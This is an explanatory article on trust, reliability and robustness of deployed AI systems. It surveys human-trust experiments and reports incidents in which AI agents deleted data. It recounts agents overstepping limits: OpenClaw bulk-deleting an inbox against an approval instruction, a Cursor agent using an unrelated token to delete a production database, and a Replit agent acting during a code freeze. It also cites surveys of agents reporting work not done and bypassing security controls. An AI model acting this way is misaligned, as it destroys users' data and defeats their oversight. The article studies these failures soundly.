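# Unexpected AI behaviour, robustness and trust in deployment

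## What trust, robustness and readiness mean

AI systems in everyday use sometimes act in ways their users or operators did not foresee. These actions may be wrong, unauthorized, or right but unexplained, and they can change how far people are willing to depend on the system. Several fields work on this problem, each with its own terms. Psychologists study trust in automation, safety engineers study reliability and robustness, and buyers and regulators decide when a system is ready for use.

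A small case from February 2026 illustrates most of the elements of trust, robustness and readiness. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer). The agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks and won her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she approved. It began deleting mail in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent a question and three orders to stop from her phone, but the agent continued, and she had to run to the computer to end it. Willison (2026) reproduced her explanation on his weblog: the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software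 condenses the earlier conversation to save space, and her instruction was lost. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine or a person. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose definition Lee and See found to be the most widely used, treat trust as an intention instead of an attitude. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The last part fits AI systems well, because their users can rarely check everything. Trust is therefore a person's willingness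 to depend on a system whose behaviour they cannot fully check.

Reliance is what a person does with the system, whether that is using it, following it, checking it or avoiding it. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust because other things also affect behaviour. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An employee may use a tool she distrusts because her employer requires it. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of trust.

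Calibrated trust matches how well a system performs on the task. People misuse a system when they trust it more than its performance warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. People who trust a useful system too little leave it idle, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

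Calibration has to hold separately for each function and situation, a property Lee and See call specificity. Yue's trust was probably well calibrated for the test inbox, where the agent had earned it over weeks. Her mistake, if it was one, was extending that trust to an inbox of a different size. Experiments can test how far trust falls after such an episode and whether it recovers.

### Three kinds of unexpected action

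The simplest kind of unexpected behaviour is a wrong result. A New York City government chatbot, whose job was to answer questions, gave businesses illegal advice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several failures of systems that their developers had judged capable.

An unauthorized act is a different problem, because the agent may carry it out without error. Rabanser and colleagues also cite Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. Even if the goods were exactly what the user wanted, this was an out-of-authorization action, which is an action by an agent that its user did not permit, whether or not harm follows. The deletions in Yue's case were also out-of-authorization actions. Better answers from the agent would not have helped her, but limits on what it could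 delete would have, as would a rollback, which returns a deployed system or its data to an earlier working version.

The remaining kind is a sound act that nobody understands when it happens. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its move 37 in the second game, on the fifth line in the middle of empty space, looked like a mistake to announcers and many players in the room, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win, according to Hassabis's *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Lee had thought AlphaGo just calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as changing his mind when he saw the move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

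When AlphaGo played move 37, the experts in the room had no good way to tell it from a blunder. The move was rare, but a bad move can be just as rare. They could judge it only from the rest of the game, which ended with an agreed winner. A doctor or driver who sees a machine do something odd often has to respond before the outcome is known, and may override a correct action or let a wrong one pass.

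### Automation surprise

Aviation researchers encountered this problem decades before language models. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) described it in *Automation surprises*, and Woods and Sarter (1998) restated that account in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA. An automation surprise occurs when the autoflight system takes an action that the crew did not expect, or fails to take one that they did. Pilots then ask questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

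The sequence usually begins well before anyone is surprised. A pilot enters a command in the wrong mode, or the system changes mode by itself in response to its sensors and internal logic. From then on, the crew is mistaken about what the system is set up to do, what it is doing and what it will do next. The displays contain the relevant data, but crews generally notice the discrepancy only when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent or failing to level off at its target altitude. By then there may be little time to recover.

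Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without being instructed immediately beforehand, users don't fully understand how it works in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. All three fit the case of Yue's inbox fairly well. The agent ran one command after another by itself, and she seems not to have anticipated what compaction could do to her instruction. She could see the commands on her phone as they ran, but she learned only from the deletions that the instruction was gone.

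Most such breakdowns in the cockpit have no serious consequences, and Woods and Sarter credit this to the pilots, who work around clumsy automation and learn when to switch it off. A good safety record is therefore ambiguous, because it is partly due to the people who catch the machine's unexpected behaviour. When an accident does happen, designers tend to reply that the system "performed as designed" and blame the operator. Woods and Sarter reject this explanation, and also the opposite one, that there is simply too much automation. They attribute the failure to poor coordination between crew and machine. Researchers have not fully settled the matter. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still counted these surprises as a significant safety concern and described two rival explanations, one centred on the individual operator's cognition and the other on how people and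 machines jointly make sense of a situation.

### Predictability is not enough

The philosopher Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, argues that removing all surprise from autonomous systems would defeat part of their purpose. People want autonomy, rather than mere automation, partly because an autonomous system can find a justifiable course of action that nobody expected. His example is Move 37, which a system that always did what its users foresaw could not have played.

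Danks distinguishes two grounds for trust. People trust a computer because they can predict what it will do, even if they do not know why. He trusts his wife because he understands her values and reasoning, although she sometimes surprises him. The first kind of trust breaks when a system behaves unexpectedly, so it is not enough for a system whose value lies partly in unexpected behaviour. The second kind would survive surprises, but it is hard to extend to machines because people attribute human reasons to behaviour that has other causes. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car who sees a ball roll into the road expects the car to slow down in case a child follows, but the software may detect only an obstacle and steer around it at full speed.

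The dilemma is real but somewhat less severe than it looks, because behaviour can be predictable in outline without being predictable in detail. Nobody in Seoul could predict AlphaGo's next move, but after a few games a spectator could predict with fair confidence that it would play legally and usually win. Similarly, a user may be unable to predict an agent's individual steps but still have good reason to expect it to stay within a budget and delete nothing without permission. This kind of trust requires evidence about the limits of the system's behaviour, which a single average score does not provide.

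### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests for a billing office, ten of each of ten types, and each gets 90 right. Their accuracy, the share of tasks they complete correctly, is the same. Agent A always fails on refunds in foreign currency and gets the other nine types right every time. Agent B fails on one request in ten of every type, with no visible pattern. The office can send those refunds to a clerk and leave the rest to agent A. With agent B, a clerk has to check all 100 requests to find the ten bad ones.

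They differ in reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that, in agent testing generally, accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate.

Now the office changes the date format in its database. Agent A handles 45 requests correctly instead of 90, and agent B handles 88 instead of 90. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs, tools or surroundings differ from those of development and testing, so agent B is more robust. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one component of reliability and give formal metrics for both. The two terms are worth distinguishing because a system can have either property without the other. The office's choice between the agents should depend on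 how often its formats change, which the original score of 90 doesn't measure.

The new date format is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The term also covers larger changes, such as different users or a different place. People often use it more loosely for any difference between test conditions and real ones. In that sense, Yue's move from a test inbox to a full one was also a distribution shift.

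### How little a clean test proves

Suppose the office next runs agent A on 1,000 new requests of the nine types it handles well, and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and high enough to matter.

Let p be the true chance of failure on each request, and let n be the number of independent trials. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean run very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still occur 5% of the time:

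(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

With 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the office would need three million clean trials.

Medicine has long used this rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero to use it when n is above 30. Drug-safety specialists also apply it to subgroups, as described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Subgroups matter for AI systems too. If only 100 of the office's 1,000 requests were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish requests is 3%, ten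 times the overall bound.

The bound means that 1,000 trials without a failure are not enough to exclude a failure rate as high as 0.3% at the usual standard of confidence. The true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore warns against using the bound as a cautious estimate in later decisions. Suppose a new system has passed 100 trials without failure, and the clerks it would replace have a known error rate of 1%. A buyer who assumes that the new system fails at its bound of 3% may reject the better option.

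The alternative in that paper is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution representing what is already known about the failure rate (the prior), updates it with the test results, and uses the whole resulting distribution. But supposedly neutral priors give different results when testing finds no failures. After 1,000 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives about 1 in 2,000. The remedy is to use real information, such as the record of similar systems, though there may not be much of it for a new kind of agent.

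Both methods assume that the trials resemble real use, and this assumption matters more than the choice between them. If Yue's agent had sorted 1,000 messages in the test inbox without error, the bound of 0.3% would have applied only to that inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the failure rate on inboxes of that size could have been anything. Her losses were also not independent, since one lost instruction led to hundreds of deletions. Similarly, repeating one test question 1,000 times shows very little about other questions. A trial also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough was the search, and how many patients did it cover, for how long?

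### Readiness

Readiness is a judgement, backed by evidence, that people may use a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. A tester can examine a claim of readiness only if it includes the purpose and conditions, as in "ready to sort inboxes of up to 500 messages, with deletions held for approval".

In safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, certification requires more than good average performance. According to Rabanser and colleagues, systems must also behave consistently, limit the severity of their failures, and degrade predictably under stress. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest of these targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If each hour counts as one trial, demonstrating that rate under the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without a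 catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

Evidence for such a low rate has to come partly from the system's design. Developers can present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They can make that argument easier by using runtime assurance, a design in which a simpler, verified component monitors a complex one and takes over before it crosses a safety limit. The complex component may then still behave unexpectedly, provided that the simpler one reliably keeps that behaviour within the limit.

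## Experiments on trust after an AI system errs

### Aversion and appreciation

Much of the research on how people react to a machine's mistakes starts from *Algorithm aversion*, a set of five experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. In several of them, the task was to forecast how well business-school students had done, using only data from their applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first watched the model perform, some a human forecaster, some both and some neither. Each then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's.

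People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though it was more accurate than the human. This was true even of participants who had just seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in the person after the same mistake. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which people stop using a fairly simple tool after even minor mistakes and penalise it more harshly than they would a human adviser.

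Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found something close to the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's had seen the model make mistakes. People may well trust an algorithm a good deal at first and lose much of that trust when they see it err. If so, research should focus on the error itself rather than on any general dislike of machines.

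Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They let some participants adjust the model's forecasts before using them. These participants were considerably more willing to use a model they knew to be imperfect, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly. Allowing larger adjustments made little further difference. The model was no more accurate than before, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result rather than a better forecast.

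All of these studies used numerical forecasts or estimates, which participants could judge by how close they were to the truth. An AI agent that writes a document or sends a message can go wrong in many more ways, some of them very strange to people.

### Whether surprise does extra damage

It may be reasonable for people to rely less on an AI system after it errs, because the error is evidence about how well the system works. Surprise has a separate effect on trust only if an unexpected error reduces trust more than an expected one when the overall error rate is the same.

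In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people apply human ideas of difficulty to a language model, and estimate its accuracy as lower when it errs on a task people find easy than on one they find hard. An easy mistake is strong evidence of incompetence in a person, because someone who cannot do long division will probably fail at calculus too. But language models do not follow the human ordering of difficulty. Models that can summarize vast amounts of text have miscounted the letters in common words, an unevenness that researchers call the jagged frontier.

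Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to the next. According to the summary by He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, people who had seen performance on one task predicted performance on another fairly well when a human had done the work, but poorly when a language model had. If both findings hold in everyday use, a single error on an easy task should damage trust in the system on many tasks, including ones it does well.

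Anthis and colleagues tested whether this extends to behaviour. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 577 US adults. Participants watched a tool make ten attempts to turn a written prompt into a diagram of connected boxes. Before each attempt, they guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning $0.10 for each correct guess. The researchers arranged the outcomes in advance so that each participant saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

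Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid $0.50. For each diagram the computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price (not the bid) and used the tool. Under this procedure, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, participants do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth. Someone who thinks the tool has a probability q of succeeding expects to win 0.50 × q dollars from an attempt. If she is indifferent to risk, she should bid that amount, so a bid of $0.25 implies that she puts the tool's chances at about 50%.

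The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both decreases were statistically significant. The reaction was still quite mild. If participants had expected the tool to succeed on the new diagrams as often as they had seen it succeed before (90%, 70% and 50% of the time), they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their actual bids were lower in every case, but fell by only $0.06 between one error and five, instead of $0.20. This comparison is rough, because participants now had to write the prompts themselves and some may have disliked the gamble. The result does not contradict Dietvorst, because these participants had no human alternative to choose.

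Mean bids were not significantly lower after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. They were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference of about one cent before rounding (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had expected clearly lower bids after easy errors, and they also found no evidence that multiple errors widened the gap.

The standard error on the gap was about one cent, so this null result is compatible with no penalty or with a penalty of about three cents. Two additional errors cost participants two or three cents, so errors on easy tasks could do as much harm as a couple of further errors, and this experiment might have missed it. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect an effect of about five cents, nearly the whole difference between seeing one error and seeing five.

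Two other results in the same study suggest a real effect. Participants answered questions before and after about how useful they expected AI to be, and their expectations fell more (or rose less) if the errors had been on easy tasks. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard tasks. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. On present evidence, surprising errors probably lower people's opinion of a system, but nobody has shown convincingly that they reduce its use beyond what the error rate explains.

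Anthis and colleagues' explanation separates two properties of a system's frontier, the boundary between what it can and can't do. The first is how closely the frontier matches what users expected beforehand, and the second is its clarity, or how certain users are about where it lies. Users need fewer observations to become certain when the frontier matches their expectations, but they can also get there through long experience or because the pattern of failures is easy to spot. In the experiment, failure on simple diagrams was odd but about as noticeable as failure on complex ones, so both groups could learn where the tool went wrong.

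In the previous section's billing office, agent A's frontier was odd but clear in this sense, and agent B's was unclear. Anthis and colleagues expect an unclear frontier to reduce reliance more than an unexpected one, and propose an experiment that independently varies how difficult the failed tasks are and how visible the pattern is. This is still a hypothesis, which they formed after seeing the result.

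### When an agent does more than its user wanted

The experiments described so far concern wrong output. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, instead studied what they call delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization. They had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how well it had succeeded, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

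| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that coursework is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because all 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without a preview or confirmation. They trusted the agent about as much on the coursework check as on trivial tasks, even though a mistake there had higher stakes and could lead them to hand in the wrong file. The students seem to have been judging the agent's actions by whether they could still be undone. They could look at the file the agent had identified before doing anything, whereas the sent email had already reached someone else and could not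 be recalled.

The study does not show that people mind unauthorized action more than wrong output, because it never compared the two directly. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse email. Every student did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected trust. Strictly, sending the email was not unauthorized, because the instructions told students to have it sent. One student acknowledged having asked for this but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. The schedule task is a better example of unauthorized action. The agent saved a file that nobody had requested, and eight students wrote that this surprised them.

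The study supports the narrower but useful conclusion that a user who asks for an action may not have consented to its last, irreversible step. A preview would have met the objection without any improvement to the email itself. This resembles Dietvorst's finding that giving people a little control over an imperfect model's output made them more willing to use it.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of complaints. The researchers collected 163,487 posts, mostly written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities of people who use AI agents for programming or run models themselves. They read some of the posts closely, used a language model to search for types of failure they had missed, and built a taxonomy of 23 "delegation failures", meaning agent behaviour that departs from the user's expectations about how to carry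 out a task. An automatic classifier then found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. Checked against human judgements, the classifier was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures in the posts.

The most common complaint, at 15.4% of instances, was that an agent kept running without making progress. People also complained that agents ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course or agreed plan (11.5%), reported work they had not done (10.3%), acted outside the task (7.5%), or took a consequential step without asking (4.2%). These figures do not show whether overstepping bothers people more than incompetence, because the researchers excluded posts that complained only that an agent could not solve a problem.

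They then surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read a short scenario for each of five failures and said whether it had ever happened to them. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how serious the failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again. Participants rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures (4.24) and said they would be particularly unlikely to delegate again after it (2.14). They rated needless requests for permission as much less serious (1.93). Participants generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice.

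Participants who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than those who only thought it plausible, and they rated the failure as less serious. Mittal and colleagues connect this to a known finding in risk research that people give more weight to dangers they have read about than to those they have experienced. But the sample alone could explain the pattern, because the researchers recruited people who use agents often, and anyone who had given up after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. The failures participants remembered may also have been milder than those in the scenarios, and probably milder than the deletions of live data that some users of coding agents have suffered.

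People who are willing to delegate again can also rely on the agent less than before. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, threw away the agent's changes and redid the work by hand. This person rated the failure as only slightly serious and was fairly likely to delegate again, but now reviews every change instead of accepting the agent's summary. A count of users would not show this difference, although the agent now saves this participant much less time.

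When Mittal and colleagues first asked survey participants to recall a failure, only about half described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, although it was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it. How often people named a type of failure was unrelated to how often they turned out to have experienced it. This calls for some caution about the largest survey on the subject, in which Huang and colleagues (2026) questioned over 80,000 people and found that unreliability was the most cited concern about AI. The concern is evidently widespread, but the number of mentions is a poor measure of how often each kind of failure happens.

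### Repairing trust

Developers often have a system apologize or explain itself after an error. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tracked trust at each step of such an episode. Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work: fetching foam bricks and counting how many remained in a store. In each task the robot first succeeded, then failed by design, then showed a sad face, apologized and asked for another chance.

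On the brick-fetching task, mean trust on a 100-point scale rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure, and rose again to 65.6 after the apology. The apology therefore restored 44% of the trust lost after the failure, compared with 38% on the counting task. Participants again found the robot friendly and communicative, but their ratings of its competence recovered only in part, which is sensible because an apology is not evidence of competence.

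After the first failure, 27 of the 30 participants (90%) were willing to give the robot another chance at a similar task. After the second, 19 (63%) were. Those who were no longer willing commonly said that two errors in two simple tasks suggested an unreliable machine. Repeated failure seems to make people less willing to give a robot another chance, even when an apology follows each time. But because every participant received the apologies, the study cannot show how many would have been willing without them.

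*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group. Its 38 participants played a computer game as firefighters alongside a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was leading someone else out of the building, which the player could not see. The refusal was sound but looked like desertion, much as AlphaGo's move 37 had looked like a blunder. The robot told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it first had to help someone evacuate.

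Trust initially fell sharply in both groups, from 8.11 to 4.26 on a ten-point scale without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, trust had returned to 7.89 among players who had received the explanation but only to 6.21 among the others. Some of the recovery in both groups was presumably due to the robot's later behaviour, since it returned after 30 seconds and worked normally from then on.

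Players in the same study also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. Their scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. These falls are almost the same size, so the questionnaire gives little reason to think that the explanation helped, although Webb and colleagues treat the result as further support because only the larger fall was statistically significant. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from one repeated question in a simple game.

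Wider research on trust repair is also mixed. According to Webb and colleagues, Esterwood and Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a robot failed repeatedly, and none fully restored trust. The robot kept failing, perhaps before trust had time to recover.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between chatbot apologies in three written scenarios. Overall, participants preferred an apology that explained the error to one that expressed sympathy, and liked a bare "I'm sorry" least. When the chatbot steered a woman towards nursing or teaching, however, they preferred sympathy, and some saw the explanation about biased training data as an excuse. They had no clear preference when the chatbot invented a research paper. They were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented source or a biased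 suggestion than after a wrong reservation time. The study measured preferences among people who had not actually lost trust in a chatbot, so it does not show that the apologies they preferred would restore trust.

### Overtrust

Errors do not always reduce reliance, even when they should. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building, navigating badly for half of them. They then released artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it go wrong minutes before. The sample was small, and participants may have assumed that a university experiment would not lead them into danger, but the result suggests that people may still follow a system they have seen fail.

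Naderi and colleagues contrast such behaviour with other experiments in which poor navigation made people less willing to follow a robot. The setting could explain much of the difference. Dietvorst's participants could choose a rival forecaster and had time to think, whereas people in a smoky building have little time to look for another way out.

People also overtrust AI systems outside emergencies. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which business users without programming skills frequently missed critical flaws in an AI system's data analysis, even after an explicit warning that the system makes mistakes. Users cannot lose trust over an error they don't notice, and the survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests that serious errors often go unnoticed.

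A study by He and colleagues describes how people can trust an AI system too much before it has done anything. Participants made a series of economic choices, such as between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for close predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much nearer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own preferences. Regular users of AI predicted no more accurately than others, so experience did not seem to help. Newer models may choose more as people expect, but if users with different preferences each expect a model to share their own, some of them will still be wrong.

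He and colleagues use a simple model to show what happens when people delegate based on such beliefs. Let b be the distance between the AI system's choice and the best choice for a user with average preferences, and let the harm from that choice be b². A user who expects the system to choose much as people do perceives only a fraction r of the distance, so she expects a harm of (rb)². If r is one half, she expects a quarter of the actual harm.

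Suppose this user loses 3 units through effort and mistakes when she decides for herself. With b = 4, she expects to lose (0.5 × 4)² = 4 by delegating, so she keeps the decision and loses 3. The developers then improve the system until b = 3. She now expects to lose only 2.25 by delegating, so she hands the decision over and loses 9. The improvement leaves her worse off because it persuades her to delegate while she would still lose less by deciding for herself. If she had first seen the system choose badly, she might have kept the decision.

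## Coding agents that deleted live data

A coding agent writes software and runs commands for its user, often with the same access to files and online services as the user. A wrong command can destroy data before anyone has read the command. In April 2026 this happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The case is unusually well documented because the company's founder and its cloud provider published accounts.

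### PocketOS

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the company's founder, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning a key or login was not the one the system expected. Instead of reporting the problem, it set out to delete a volume, a block of disk storage at the cloud provider Railway.

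To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database, the live one customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

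Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's system had carried out the request immediately. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used did not allow this.

The two parties therefore agree about the command, but Crane is the only source for the task, the obstacle and the agent's instructions. The agent's reason for acting is even less certain. When Crane asked it to explain, it produced text saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. The explanation fits the events, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation on request whether or not it describes the real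 cause.

The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git, a program that records successive versions of files, unless the user requested them. Crane took this as proof that the agent had broken its safety rules. But the rule did not literally cover a request to Railway. Most people would extend it to databases, but a program that enforced only the wording would have let the request through.

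Railway kept its ordinary volume backups inside the volume, so the deletion removed them too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses, his customers, rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

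Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, used them to restore the data within an hour on Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently full. The Deep Dive reported that a three-month gap remained. Crane's own restoration on Saturday had left a matching gap, so The Deep Dive may have repeated outdated information.

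Railway had taken some false comfort from its testing. Crane quotes Cooper's first reply, which said that such a deletion shouldn't be possible and added, "We have evals for this", meaning tests of agent behaviour. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which has a fixed set of tools and submits destructive changes for review. Cursor's agent deleted the data by a different route, which those tests probably did not cover.

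Crane's trust in Railway fell and recovered within days. By Saturday he had contacted lawyers and was advising other customers to reconsider using the company. By 27 April, with the data back, he wrote that he had always loved the service and wanted to help improve it. Getting the data back seems to have mattered more to him than any explanation. Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours, has added a delay for backups, and plans to make it clearer what each token can do. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive published their articles.

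### Other deletions and their causes

The data loss at PocketOS happened mainly because a token for managing domains also had permission to delete a database. Other agents have destroyed data for different reasons.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's report that it acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The founder had forbidden changes and learned of the deletion only afterwards. The agent apparently ignored the instruction, but its report is no better evidence of the cause than the text that Crane received.

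Summer Yue's inbox agent also acted against an instruction, but by her account the software had removed the instruction when it condensed the conversation, a process called compaction. That problem is easier to fix, because developers can keep such instructions outside the part that gets condensed. If an agent still has an instruction and acts against it anyway, repeating the instruction may do little.

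In September 2026 a developer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone, according to TechRadar's *I broke something*. Ten jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, its cleanup script followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to.

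The script deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Of these, 48,218 were live and only 7,332 were files the developer wanted gone. The script also destroyed Git's stored copies, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not recover the contents. The agent apparently wrongly believed that the junctions were part of the copy, rather than ignoring the order to spare the originals. The story comes from a since-deleted Reddit post, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently.

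A similar error is somewhat better documented. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his home folder during a cleanup. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had got a folder's path wrong in a delete command. OpenAI later confirmed that it had received reports of unauthorized file deletion and said it was adding safeguards.

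### Limiting what the agent can reach

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. If an agent has a narrowly scoped token, the server refuses any request outside the token's permissions. This check does not depend on what the agent has read, retained or assumed, so it would still protect against requests outside those permissions if the agent lost an instruction or guessed wrongly.

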